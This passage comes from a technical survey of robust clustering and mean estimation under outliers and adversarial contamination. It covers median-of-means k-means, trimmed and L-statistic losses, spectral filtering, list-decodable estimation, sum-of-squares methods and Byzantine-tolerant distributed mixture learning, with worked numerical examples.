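A cluster missing from more than half of the blocks has hardly any influence on the median. With blocks of 25 points, this happens to clusters with less than 2.7 per cent of the data. A real cluster of 25 points would therefore have hardly any influence, even though it outnumbers the 20 outliers. With 80 blocks of about 12 points, the threshold rises to 5.6 per cent, so the cluster with 5 per cent of the data also falls below it.

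### Drawing the blocks with replacement

*K-bMOM* (Brunet-Saumard, Genetay and Saumard, 2020) draws every block at random from the whole dataset, with replacement, so that the size and number of blocks can be chosen independently. A block of b points is free of outliers with probability (1 − ε)^b. If this probability exceeds one half and there are enough blocks, most of them will be clean. For ε = 0.02, blocks can have up to 34 points instead of 24.

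The table applies their formula to 2 per cent corruption and gives the number of blocks that guarantees a clean majority with 99 per cent probability.

| Points per block | Blocks needed | Chance that a block misses a 5% cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 61 | 40% |
| 25 | 216 | 28% |
| 30 | about 1,100 | 21% |
| 34 | about 230,000 | 17% |

Resampling therefore helps, but the last few points per block take a lot of computation. It also can't help a real cluster smaller than the set of outliers, because any block size that keeps most blocks free of outliers also keeps most of them free of points from that cluster.

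The K-bMOM algorithm has a second safeguard against missing clusters. It first runs k-means++ seeding in every block and keeps the centres from the block with the median cost. In each round, it then draws new blocks and assigns their points to the nearest current centre. It updates the centres only in blocks where every cluster has at least two points, and again keeps the centres from the block with the median cost. Finally, it averages the centres from the last ten rounds.

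If a current centre sits on a planted group of outliers, only blocks with at least two points near that centre qualify under the two-point rule, so the algorithm selects blocks that contain outliers. It therefore needs good initial centres.

Brunet-Saumard and colleagues tested the seeding on three groups of 300 points in the plane, using 250 blocks of 18 points. When they multiplied the coordinates of 27 random points by 20, the starting centres from ordinary k-means++ correctly labelled 34 per cent of the real points, and those from the block version correctly labelled 95 per cent. The sum of squared distances from the real points to the starting centres was about 8,800 for ordinary k-means++ and about 1,000 for the block version. When the 27 outliers formed a distant cluster instead, ordinary k-means++ correctly labelled 66 per cent and the block version 94 per cent.

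### What the error bounds assume

Klochkov and colleagues need only a finite variance, so their theory covers data with very heavy tails. Their method considers only sets of centres in which every centre is the nearest one for at least a share α/2 of the samples. Among these, it picks the set with the lowest median-of-means score. In d dimensions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess distortion is then at most of order

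V√((kd + log(1/δ))/(αn)).

They also prove that the dependence on α and n cannot be improved in general. For four centres on a line, every method has an excess of at least V/(60√(αn)) on some distribution, with probability at least 1/4. With one centre the error can fall as fast as 1/n, but with several it may fall only as 1/√n, even on bounded data.

The user has to know α or a lower bound for it. Klochkov and colleagues prove a weaker bound for a version that needs neither. This weaker bound depends on how far out the tails still matter compared with the benefit of adding the k-th centre.

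The α/2 rule also prevents a planted group whose share is below α/2 from having its own centre. But the theorem assumes that every sample is real, and Klochkov and colleagues leave adversarial corruption to future work. Cherapanamjeri and Lee showed that a guarantee for heavy tails does not automatically hold under adversarial corruption. Klochkov and colleagues' method is also only theoretical, because their paper gives no way to search the candidate sets.

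Brunet-Saumard and colleagues do allow adversarial outliers, up to a quarter of the number of blocks. In return, every inlier must lie within a distance M of the origin. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−3B/64), the excess distortion is then at most

512 max{Ms√(B/n), k(Ms + M²/2)/√n},

where s is the root-mean-square length of a real sample. With B = 4z, the first part is of order Ms√ε. The bound applies to the exact minimiser of the median score over disjoint blocks, which nobody knows how to compute efficiently, and not to the resampling algorithm.

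The constant makes the bound useless at ordinary levels of corruption. If s is close to M, the first part falls below M² only when ε is below about one in a million. If the analyst knows M, discarding every sample longer than M gives a better bound. For any set of centres, the remaining outliers can change the mean squared distance to the nearest centre by at most 4εM², so the best k-means solution on the remaining data has an excess of at most 8εM² plus the usual sampling error. Median-of-means has the better rate only when s is much smaller than M.

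*Uniform Concentration Bounds toward a Unified Framework for Robust Clustering* (Paul, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) gives a related method that can be run directly. At each step, the method finds the block with the median cost and moves the centres to lower that block's cost. A step takes about as long as a step of Lloyd's algorithm, but the search may stop at a poor local optimum.

Paul and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser of the median-of-means objective has excess distortion of order at most √(z/n) when z of the n points are corrupted and k and the dimension are fixed. The proof assumes bounded inliers and needs only slightly more than 2z blocks. The bound shrinks like n^(−1/4) if z grows like √n, but it doesn't shrink if the corrupted fraction stays fixed, and they call it "meaningless" in that case.

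Their experiments combined median-of-means with power k-means, which replaces the distance to the nearest centre with a smooth average of the distances to all centres and so avoids some local optima. With 25 per cent outliers and between 3 and 100 clusters, this combination gave the most accurate labels of the nine methods compared. It also stayed fairly stable as the share of outliers rose to 50 per cent.

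These results are weak evidence for or against the theorem. Paul and colleagues used about twice as many blocks as outliers, so with 25 per cent outliers each block had only about two points, far too few to represent 20 clusters. They also drew the outliers uniformly from the range of the real data, where a single outlier can do little harm.

### When median-of-means is the right tool

De Juan and Mazuelas show that median-of-means estimates a one-dimensional mean with error of order σ√ε under replacement, which is the best possible order if the only assumption is a finite variance. Their result uses between 2 and 2.5 times as many blocks as outliers, or more if a small sample requires it, and their proof covers corruption of up to 40 per cent. The constant in their bound rises steeply as the number of blocks per outlier approaches 2, and is about nine times as large at 2.1 as at 2.5.

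Better-behaved data don't help if the blocks stay that large. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that an adversary can still cause an error of order σ√ε for every distribution with a finite third moment. Smaller blocks do better, but they introduce another error when the data are skewed.

Suppose each block has m points, so the block averages have a spread of about σ/√m. Outliers can corrupt up to a fraction εm of the blocks, which moves the median of the block averages by about εm times this spread, or σε√m. If the data are skewed, this median also differs from the mean by about σ/m, even without outliers. Larger blocks increase the first error but reduce the second, and the two balance at m = ε^(−2/3), where each is of order σε^(2/3).

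No choice of blocks can improve this order for all light-tailed distributions. The trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values at both ends, does better on sub-Gaussian data, with an error of order σε√log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the excess distortion is about 0.0022σ² for median-of-means and 0.0005σ² for the trimmed mean. If the distribution is symmetric and smooth enough near its centre, skew does not add a second error, and median-of-means with small blocks reaches an error of order σε. Normal data meet these conditions, and no method achieves a better order on them.

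These results are for the mean of a single group of one-dimensional data. They show that median-of-means is a sensible choice for heavy-tailed or symmetric data, but is less accurate than it could be on skewed data with light tails.

### Giving small costs more weight

*Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization* (Maurer, Paudice and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that does not use blocks. For each candidate set of centres, it sorts the samples by loss and takes a weighted average of the losses, called an L-statistic, in which the weights fall with rank and reach zero at a cutoff. The method then chooses the centres that minimise this average. If all the weights before the cutoff are equal, it minimises the trimmed loss.

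The theorem bounds the excess distortion by a chosen tolerance, provided that the outliers are not concentrated around a worse set of centres. This condition applies to any centres whose excess distortion on the real distribution is above the tolerance. Within every sufficiently small distance of those centres, there must be clearly fewer points, counting both real points and outliers, than within the same distance of the good centres.

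An adversary can break this condition by planting many copies of a single point. Because the real data have some spread, the planted point has more neighbours within a small enough distance than all the good centres combined. The theorem then gives no guarantee, although trimmed k-means can withstand such an attack when the real groups are large and far apart. The result is best suited to scattered noise, and Maurer and colleagues distinguish their assumption from the worst-case corruption studied elsewhere.

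Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for one centre with equal weights. The algorithm used instead works like k-means--, except that each centre moves to a weighted average of its samples. There is no guarantee of how close its result comes to the minimum.

One of their experiments measured the fit to new data directly. The training set had 1,000 images of sneakers, 1,000 of trousers and, as outliers, 2,000 images from eight other classes of clothing. The test set had only sneakers and trousers. With k = 2, their centres had lower distortion on the test images than centres found after a standard outlier filter, at every cutoff they tried between 40 and 100 per cent. The outliers were ordinary images and were not chosen adversarially.

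| Method | Outliers the theory allows | Real data | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klochkov and colleagues | none | finite variance | no algorithm given |
| Brunet-Saumard and colleagues | up to B/4, anywhere | bounded | yes, but the bound is for an idealised version |
| Paul and colleagues | fewer than B/2, anywhere | bounded | yes, but it may stop at a local optimum |
| Maurer and colleagues | any share that avoids rival solutions | bounded | yes, but it may stop at a local optimum |

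### Guarding against every nearby distribution

*Distributionally Robust K-Means Clustering* (Malik, Kargin and Hassibi, 2026) addresses a different problem, that the real distribution may differ somewhat from the sample. It measures the difference by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Its method minimises the highest expected loss over all distributions within a distance r of the data.

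This reduces to a problem that a computer can handle. Each sample x gets a weight π_j for each centre μ_j, with the weights adding up to one, and the method minimises the average over all samples of

Σ π_j|x − μ_j|² + |x − Σ π_jμ_j|²/(γ − 1).

The parameter γ is above 1 and gets closer to 1 as r grows. The algorithm alternates between choosing the weights and moving the centres. No step increases the objective, and the algorithm converges quickly near a well-behaved local minimum.

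With one centre, the method gives no protection against outliers, because both terms are multiples of |x − μ|² and the best centre is the ordinary mean for any γ. A share ε of outliers at a distance L moves the mean by about εL. The resulting excess distortion, ε²L², grows without limit as L increases.

The guarantee covers corrupted data only if the radius r is large enough to include the real distribution. Malik and colleagues show that a radius of about D√ε plus a term for sampling error is enough, where ε is the fraction of outliers and D is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the inliers and the outliers. With 2 per cent outliers, D√ε is about 1.4 if D = 10 and 141 if D = 1,000. The theorem also assumes that the outliers are drawn independently from a fixed distribution with light tails, so it doesn't cover an adversary who looks at the data before choosing the outliers.

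The guarantee for new data is weak when the radius is large. Moving a distribution by a distance r changes the root-mean-square distance to any fixed centres by at most r, so on new data the robust centres have a root-mean-square distance at most 2r above the best possible. But the same argument gives the same bound for ordinary k-means. With D = 1,000 and 2 per cent outliers, the bound allows either method to be 283 above the best possible.

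The approach makes more sense when every data point may be slightly inaccurate or when there are few data points. Even then, the radius needed to account for sampling error shrinks slowly in high dimensions as data is added. In ten dimensions, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many data points.

In experiments the method did better than these bounds suggest. Malik and colleagues took 2,000 images of dresses, sandals and bags and added random noise to 40 per cent of them. Over repeated runs, their method classified an average of 84 per cent of images correctly, and never less than 81 per cent, while k-means++ averaged 63 per cent with a low of 33 per cent. They also checked whether the points farthest from the centres were the corrupted ones. On 500 images of digits, 2.5 per cent of them corrupted, their method found all the outliers in every run, while k-means++ with capped probabilities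 found 96 per cent on average. On 1,000 images with k = 20, the capped version did better, finding 98 per cent of the outliers to their method's 89 per cent.

Preparing for the worst nearby distribution can conflict with resisting outliers. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that one common such method counts only the samples with the largest losses, whereas a defence against outliers should give those samples less weight. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (2023) therefore treats the two problems separately. Its set of possible distributions allows for both a small shift of all the data and an arbitrary change to a share ε of the data. It also requires a bound on the moments of the real data to rule out distributions with extreme tails, much as the floor of εσ² for a single centre depends on a bound on the variance.

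## What can be recovered in high dimensions?

Coordinatewise medians estimate a centre accurately despite outliers in a few dimensions, but not in thousands. Suppose a single group of normally distributed data has d = 10,000 coordinates, each with standard deviation σ, and an adversary adds outliers until they make up ε = 0.05 of the sample. If every outlier lies far out on the positive side of every coordinate, each median moves to the 52.6th percentile of the real samples, only 0.066σ above the true centre. The Euclidean error over all 10,000 coordinates is then 0.066σ × √10,000 = 6.6σ.

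An error of this size can cause most of a group to be mislabelled. Suppose a second group lies 6σ away and the analyst knows its centre exactly, while the error in the first centre is at right angles to the line between the groups. Samples from the first group are then closer, on average, to the wrong centre, and about two thirds of them get the wrong label, compared with 0.135 per cent if both centres were correct.

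The geometric median does little better. If the outliers all lie very far away in one direction, it is off by about 5.3σ, and Diakonikolas and Kane note that the errors of both medians can grow like ε√d. Discarding distant points doesn't solve the problem, because a real sample's small deviations in 10,000 dimensions add up, putting nearly all real samples between 98σ and 102σ from the centre. An adversary can put all the outliers 100σ away in the same direction, which moves the mean by 5σ without making any outlier unusually distant.

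A much smaller error is possible in principle. Two normal groups whose centres are 0.132σ apart can look identical after 5 per cent contamination, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.066σ. The Tukey median, a point close to the middle of the data in every direction, has an error of order εσ in any dimension, but computing it is NP-hard. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gave the first polynomial-time methods whose error does not grow with the dimension.

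### Filtering along the direction of largest variance

The spectral filter, the faster of these methods, relies on the fact that outliers that move the mean in some direction also increase the variance in that direction. If a share ε of outliers moves the mean by δ, they must lie about δ/ε away from the true centre along that direction, so they add about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. In the example with outliers at 100σ, the variance in their direction is about 476σ² instead of σ². Outliers at the same distance in random directions would be much harder to find but would do much less harm. With 200,000 of them, their effects on the mean nearly cancel, and it moves by only about 0.01σ.

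For normal data with a known σ, the filter works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining samples.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is largest, which is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
3. If this variance exceeds σ² by at most a constant times σ²ε log(1/ε), return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each sample lies from the mean along this direction. Find a distance beyond which there are several times as many samples as normal data would have, remove all of those samples, and go back to step 1.

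A suitable distance always exists in step 4. If the tails did not contain too many samples at any distance, nearly all the outliers would lie within a few multiples of σ√log(1/ε), and they could add at most order σ²ε log(1/ε) to the variance. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that fewer than a third of the removed samples are inliers. The filter therefore removes fewer than z/2 inliers over all rounds.

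Some outliers may remain when the filter stops, but they can no longer move the mean far. For ε = 0.05, ε log(1/ε) is 0.15, so suppose the filter stops when no direction has a variance above 1.15σ². Suppose also that the inliers have the right mean and variance, and that outliers still make up 5 per cent of the data, with their mean at a distance D from the inliers' mean. The variance in the direction between the two means is then at least 0.95σ² + 0.05 × 0.95 × D², so D is at most 2.05σ and the overall mean is off by at most 0.10σ. In general, the error is of order σε√log(1/ε), whatever the dimension. The guarantee requires on the order of d/ε² samples, or 4 million in this example if we ignore constants.

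If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, they can no longer compare the data with normal tails. A randomised filter instead takes the εn samples farthest out along the suspicious direction and removes each with probability proportional to its squared distance from the mean. On average, this removes at least as many outliers as inliers. The error is of order σ√ε, which matches the lower bound for data with bounded variance.

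*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) gives a version of the filter for sub-Gaussian data. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, randomised filters usually need only a few rounds on real datasets with planted outliers.

### The price of speed

The filter's error is larger than the best possible by a factor of order √log(1/ε). When an adversary can only add points, a more elaborate filter removes this factor in polynomial time. When the adversary can replace points, Diakonikolas and Kane report that any improvement takes more than polynomial time for statistical-query algorithms. Such algorithms use averages of chosen functions over the data source, each accurate to within a small tolerance, rather than individual samples. Means, covariances and the steps of Lloyd's algorithm can all be computed this way, so the lower bound covers most known methods, but it does not rule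 out every fast algorithm. For a single centre, the loss is also small, since √log(1/ε) is only 1.7 at ε = 0.05.

A similar lower bound applies to the number of samples. Suppose the analyst knows that all but s coordinates of the true mean are zero, but not which ones. With unlimited computing time, about s log(d/s)/ε² samples are enough to estimate the mean despite the outliers. The known polynomial-time methods need about s² log(d/s)/ε², and the statistical-query bound suggests that this is unavoidable. For d = 10,000, s = 10 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, this means 28,000 samples with unlimited computing time and 280,000 with the polynomial-time methods. Both are far below the 4 million needed when every coordinate may be non-zero.

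### Treating the other clusters as outliers

The filter cannot work directly on data with several groups, because real groups inflate the variance, as outliers do. With two equal groups 10σ apart, the variance along the line between them is 26σ² even without corruption. If one group is much smaller than the other, the filter may remove it as a set of outliers.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) treats one group, a share α of all the points, as the good data, and everything else, including the other real groups, as the work of an adversary. When α is one half or less, no method can determine which centre is right, because the adversary can place an exact copy of the good group elsewhere. The method therefore returns a short list of candidate centres and guarantees that at least one is accurate. This is called list-decodable estimation.

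If the good group has variance at most σ² in every direction, the best candidate is within order σ/√α of the group's centre, up to logarithmic factors. To see why in a simplified case, suppose we could divide the data into 1/α sets of αn points, each with variance at most σ² in every direction. Some set then contains at least a fraction α of the good group. The mean of these shared points is at most σ√((1 − α)/α) from the good group's mean, and the same bound applies to its distance from the set's mean. For α = 0.1 the bound is 3σ, so the means of the set and the good group are at most 6σ apart.

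In practice, outliers may not fit into any tight set. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues solves an optimisation problem whose objective is low if all the data are good. When the objective is high, the algorithm uses the solution to identify and remove the points responsible. It then looks for clusters among the remaining points and runs again on each cluster.

Because the algorithm doesn't depend on which group is the good one, the same list contains a candidate near every real group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. If the groups are farther apart than a suitable multiple of σ/√α, the candidates are accurate enough to cluster the data, even with additional adversarial points. For k equal groups, σ/√α equals σ√k, so clustering with outliers required almost the same separation as the best fast methods at the time required on clean data.

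If the only assumption is bounded variance, the centres must be far apart for samples to be labelled accurately, even if the true centres are known. Suppose the centres of ten equal groups are all 10σ√10, or about 32σ, apart. By Chebyshev's inequality, noise moves a sample more than halfway towards any particular other centre with probability at most 0.4 per cent. With nine other centres, up to 3.6 per cent of samples could get the wrong label.

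Once the data has been split into groups, the spectral filter can make the estimated centres more accurate. With ten equal groups and 0.5 per cent corruption, outliers make up at most about 5 per cent of any group. For normally distributed data, the filter can reduce the error of each centre from several σ to roughly 0.1σ, not counting the error from mislabelled points.

### Unequal spreads and faster algorithms

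The condition on σ/√α requires a large separation when one group is much wider than the others, because σ has to cover the widest group. If one of four equal groups has a spread of 100 and the rest have a spread of 1, every pair of groups must be about 200 apart, ignoring constants, even though the narrow groups would be distinct at a small fraction of that distance.

*Clustering Mixtures of Bounded Covariance Distributions Under Optimal Separation* (2023) replaces this with a condition that depends on the spreads of the two groups in each pair. It gives the first polynomial-time algorithm under this condition for groups of nearly equal size. No method can always find the right clustering when the group sizes are unequal. Suppose 250 samples lie at each of 0, 10, 1,000 and 1,010, and the analyst knows there are three groups. The samples at 0 and 10 could form one wide group, with separate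 narrow groups at 1,000 and 1,010, or the samples at 1,000 and 1,010 could form the wide group, with separate narrow groups at 0 and 10. Both clusterings satisfy the separation condition.

In such cases the algorithm returns a refinement, a list of smaller groups that can be merged into the true ones. In this example, the smaller groups would be the four positions. If no group contains a large part that is much tighter than the whole group, the algorithm finds the true clustering even when group sizes are unequal. Well-conditioned log-concave distributions, including round normal ones, meet this condition.

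Running time has also improved. Older spectral methods compute k leading directions of the data, which takes time of order ndk. In 2022, Diakonikolas, Kane, Kongsgaard, Li and Tian used list-decodable estimation to cluster groups with bounded variance in time n^(1+c)·d, for any fixed c > 0. The exponent of n can be made arbitrarily close to 1, which is the exponent for reading the data once.

### Longer lists and smaller errors

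For a normal group, the best candidate can be within order σ√log(1/α) of the true centre, and no list of length polynomial in 1/α can do better. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can reduce the error to aσ for any a > 0. The list needs about

L = exp(C log²(1/α)/a²)

candidates for some constant C, whatever the dimension, and they prove that this is the best possible order in the exponent.

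The proof bounds the number of centres that could be correct. Suppose the sample is so large that the analyst knows the density of the data exactly. A centre is possible only if the density of a normal group around it, multiplied by α, never exceeds the density of the data. Take a list of possible centres, and let qᵢ be the probability that a point drawn from the group around centre i is closer to that centre than to any other on the list. The region closest to centre i then contains at least a fraction αqᵢ of the data. These regions don't overlap, so the αqᵢ add up to at most 1 and the qᵢ add up to at most 1/α. If the centres are so far apart that every qᵢ is at least one half, the list has at most 2/α entries, or eight for α = 0.25.

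When the centres are closer together, the qᵢ are smaller, and the argument needs another lower bound. Let pᵢ be the probability that a random normal vector has a larger inner product with centre i than with any other centre. These probabilities add up to 1. After restricting the problem to a small region and for a up to 1, Chen and colleagues prove that

qᵢ ≥ pᵢ exp(ca√log(1/pᵢ))

for some constant c. If there are L centres and every pᵢ equals 1/L, the qᵢ add up to at least exp(ca√log L). Since this sum cannot exceed 1/α, log L is at most log²(1/α)/(c²a²). The general proof also handles unequal pᵢ.

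For α = 0.25 and C = 1, the list has about seven candidates at an error of σ, 2,200 at σ/2 and 10⁸³ at σ/10. The algorithm uses a filter based on higher moments to find a low-dimensional subspace that contains all the plausible centres, then prunes the candidates inside it. For fixed α and a, its running time is polynomial in d. But the number of samples it needs includes a term exp(L), so achieving a small error is still impractical.

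A long list becomes more useful when the analyst has some trusted samples, because about (log L)/a² of them are enough to pick a good candidate from a list of L. With C = 1, α = 0.25 and an error of σ/2, about 31 trusted samples are enough in any dimension. Estimating the centre in 10,000 dimensions from trusted samples alone would take about 40,000.

### What sum-of-squares proofs add

For 100 equal groups, a separation of σ√k is 10σ, ignoring constants. Normally distributed groups can be much closer. Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms*, report that learning the centres of such groups in polynomial time requires a separation of order σ√(log k), which is about 2.1σ for 100 groups, again ignoring constants.

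Methods based on the variance need wider gaps between groups because the variance only loosely limits the tails. If we know only the variance of a group, the mean of its most extreme 1 per cent could be as much as 10σ from the centre. For normal data, the fourth moment lowers this bound to 4.2σ and the eighth moment lowers it to 3.2σ, while the true value is 2.7σ. A method that uses higher moments can therefore separate closer groups.

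The difficulty is that the algorithm must check the moments of a candidate group in every direction. For the variance, one eigenvector calculation is enough. For higher moments, nobody knows a fast method that works for all data. A sum-of-squares proof can settle infinitely many directions at once. For example, suppose a group contains the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and v = (v₁, v₂) is any direction. The fourth powers of the projections onto v add up to v₁⁴ + v₂⁴. To prove that this is never more than (v₁² + v₂²)², it is enough to write the difference as a square:

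(v₁² + v₂²)² − v₁⁴ − v₂⁴ = (√2·v₁v₂)².

A computer can search for proofs of this type, up to a fixed degree, in polynomial time.

The clustering algorithm looks for a set of αn samples whose moments have such a proof. Choosing the samples directly would mean trying an enormous number of sets, so the algorithm solves a relaxed problem in which it only has to find consistent values for certain averages over possible sets. The argument that a valid set cannot mix distant groups is also a sum-of-squares proof, so it still applies to the relaxed solution, and the algorithm can recover the groups from that solution.

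A method that uses proofs about the q-th moment requires separation of order σk^(2/q). For 100 groups, k^(2/q) is 10 for q = 4, 3.2 for q = 8 and 1.8 for q = 16, although the constants grow with q. The method needs d^(O(q)) samples and (nd)^(O(q)) time, both of which grow quickly with q. In 10,000 dimensions, the standard matrix for fourth moments alone has 10¹⁶ entries.

Short proofs of this kind exist for every sub-Gaussian distribution. *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm* (Hopkins and Tiegel, 2026) extends the approach to any data with a bounded q-th moment, but its proved bound on the moment is too high by a factor that depends on the dimension. The required separation therefore becomes σd^(1/4 − 1/(2q))·k^(2/q). For q = 8 and d = 10,000, this improves on σ√k only if there are more than 1,000 groups.

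Hopkins and Tiegel's result is more useful for estimating a single centre. With bounded fourth moments, the error is of order ε^(3/4)d^(1/8), in units of the noise level. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, this is 0.018, compared with 0.032 for the spectral filter and a lowest possible order of 0.006. At this dimension, the filter is better once ε exceeds 1 per cent. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can replace d^(1/8) with an arbitrarily small power of d, and cite an unconditional result that sum-of-squares proofs of any fixed degree cannot reduce this factor to a constant.

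### Gaussian groups of any shape

The groups so far have had different centres, but two normal groups can share a centre and differ in shape, as when a long horizontal ellipse crosses a vertical one. Δ is then zero, and k-means cannot find the groups. Theorists instead measure the difference between two groups by their total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

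Bakshi and co-authors, and separately Liu and Moitra, gave polynomial-time algorithms that learn a mixture of any fixed number k of Gaussians when a small share of the data is corrupted. Liu and Moitra require every pair of groups to differ by at least a constant in total variation and the groups' shares to be simple fractions. Bakshi and co-authors need no such separation to learn the distribution as a whole. They first use sum-of-squares proofs to split the data wherever some groups clearly differ, and then recover the similar groups that remain from their joint moments. The splitting step relies on the fact that few samples from a Gaussian lie far from the centre and few lie in any very thin slab.

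The degree of the polynomial in the running time grows with k. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed in 2017 that statistical-query algorithms cannot avoid this, even on clean data. In their example, k thin groups are stacked like pancakes along a hidden direction, so that the first 2k − 1 moments of the whole dataset match those of a single normal distribution. The data are exactly normal in every direction perpendicular to the hidden one. The groups barely overlap, so anyone who knew the hidden direction could label almost every sample. But a statistical-query algorithm needs resources of order d^(ck) to find that direction, for some constant c > 0.

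The table gives orders of magnitude, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. In the last two rows, the error is the total variation distance between the learned and true mixtures.

| Result | Noise in each group | Separation | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | bounded variance | σ/√α | σ/√α | polynomial |
| Diakonikolas, Kane, Kongsgaard, Li and Tian | bounded variance | σ/√α | σ/√α | n^(1+c)·d |
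| Sum-of-squares, q-th moment | sub-Gaussian | σk^(2/q) | σ/α^(2/q) | (nd)^(O(q)) |
| Liu and Moitra | normal, any shape | constant total variation | a power of ε | polynomial for fixed k |
| Bakshi and co-authors | normal, any shape | none | a power of ε | polynomial for fixed k |

### When the shape of the noise is known

Only normal noise and similar distributions require a separation of σ√log k. Kalavasis and colleagues study groups that all have the same known shape. They compute the Fourier transform of the data, which is the transform of the noise multiplied by a sum of simple waves, one for each centre. Dividing by the transform of the noise leaves the waves, whose frequencies give the centres.

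The division also magnifies random errors. At frequency 5 in one dimension, with σ = 1, the transform of normal noise is about 0.0000037, so dividing by it multiplies errors by about 270,000. For Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, the factor is only 13.5. Kalavasis and colleagues can therefore learn the centres of Laplace groups in polynomial time however close together they are, even when the groups overlap too much for anyone to label the samples correctly. However, the theorem assumes clean data, and the division would also magnify an adversary's changes to the transform.

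Knowing the noise distribution can also help with outliers. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, assume that the outliers are normal samples with the same spread as the inliers, but that an adversary chooses a separate centre for each. This is a natural model for a dataset in which one group contains more than half the samples and the rest belong to any number of other groups. With enough data, the error under this model can be made as small as desired, whereas under Huber's model it cannot fall below order εσ however much data there is.

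Their algorithm gives distant points exponentially small weights and keeps only the directions in which the weighted data still vary. Repeating this reduces the problem to a few dimensions, where an exhaustive search is feasible. To get within aσ of the centre, the algorithm needs roughly d/a² + 2^(C/a²) samples for some constant C. With C = 1, the second term is 16 for a = 0.5 and about 10³⁰ for a = 0.1. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that this exponential term is unavoidable even in one dimension.

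### Mixtures learned from corrupted machines

Large datasets are often spread over many machines. Each machine can fit its own mixture and send only the estimated groups to a central server, which combines them. An adversary may then corrupt these messages instead of the samples. If a machine sends false estimates, simple averaging can give arbitrarily bad results.

The server also has to work out which estimates refer to the same group, because machines may number the groups differently. An earlier method treats each machine's message as a unit. It finds the smallest ball that is centered on a message and contains at least half of all messages, discards messages far outside that ball, and combines the rest. This requires more than half of the machines to be completely honest.

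Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-tolerant distributed learning of finite mixture models under partial corruptions*, let the adversary corrupt single groups within a message. If each of five groups is independently corrupted on 20 per cent of the machines, only 33 per cent of the machines send a fully correct message, although 80 per cent of the estimates for each group are correct. Their method works as follows:

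1. It takes each machine in turn as a possible reference and matches every estimate from the other machines to the nearest group on the reference machine.
2. For each group, it finds the smallest radius around the reference estimate that contains matched estimates numbering at least half the machines.
3. It chooses the reference machine with the smallest total radius.
4. For each group, it discards estimates beyond a multiple of that radius and averages the rest.

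An honest majority for every group is not enough to identify the true groups. Suppose three machines report the groups (x, b, c), (a, x, c) and (a, b, x). The true groups could be a, b and c, with one estimate on each machine replaced by x. They could also be a, b and x, in which case the third machine is honest and the other two each report a false c. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that at least one machine is completely honest. This still leaves three possibilities in the example, since any of the three machines could be the honest one. To exclude such cases, their theorem also requires that no corrupted machine has a majority of close matches for all its groups.

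If, in addition, few false estimates lie close to the true groups and every machine has enough data, the error is of order 1/√N, where N is the total number of samples. This is the same order as if the server knew which estimates were false. False estimates that pass the filter add to the error in proportion to their number.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on vibration signals from machine bearings with nine types of fault. A neural network reduced each signal to ten numbers, and 20 machines each received 1,000 samples. The false estimates came from a sensor at the other end of the motor. The table shows the median adjusted Rand index over 300 runs. This index measures how well the clusters match the true fault types, and is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random labels.

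| Corrupted estimates per group | No protection | Filtering whole machines | Filtering each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| 10% | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.984 |
| 20% | 0.871 | 0.872 | 0.984 |
| 40% | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.984 |

At 20 per cent, only about three of the 20 machines were still fully honest on average, so filtering out whole machines could not rely on an honest majority. The 2017 spectral filter and a trimmed average of the estimates did almost as well as the new method, with the spectral filter scoring 0.983 at every level. But the spectral filter depended on the new method's matching step. All machines also started their fits from an estimate made on an honest machine, which made the local fits easier than usual.

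The guarantee covers false messages but not planted samples. An adversary who adds one very distant sample to each of the 20 machines controls only 0.1 per cent of the data but may spoil every local fit. The server would then have no majority of correct fits.

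## What must the user know in advance?

The user of a trimming method must supply the number of clusters, k, and the number of points to discard, z. Most guarantees for these methods also require a lower bound on the size of the smallest real cluster, such as the 3z points that Jiang and Zhou assume. In practice, the user has to guess these numbers.

Suppose the real samples are the whole numbers from 1 to 20, from 51 to 70 and from 101 to 104, and an adversary has planted two points at 500. The right settings are k = 3 and z = 2. The table gives the lowest trimmed k-means cost for these and other settings.

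| Clusters | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 4 | z = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 42,659 | 38,673 | 7,215 | 4,387 | 1,330 |
| k = 3 | 7,215 | 5,825 | 1,335 | 1,145 | 830 |
| k = 4 | 1,335 | 1,240 | 835 | 655 | 330 |

With the right settings, the best clustering discards the planted pair and separates the three real groups. If z is 1, at least one planted point has to stay. Putting it in a real group would add more than 120,000 to the clustering objective, so the best clustering gives the pair a centre and merges the small group with its neighbour.

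Setting z slightly too high does little harm here. Up to z = 5, the method only trims a few extra samples from the edges of the large groups. At z = 6, it can discard the whole small group along with the planted pair and use the spare centre to split one of the large groups. If the adversary had planted nothing, the method could have lost the small group at z = 4.

With k = 2 and z = 2, the small group again merges with its neighbour. With k = 4 and z = 2, one of the large groups splits in two.

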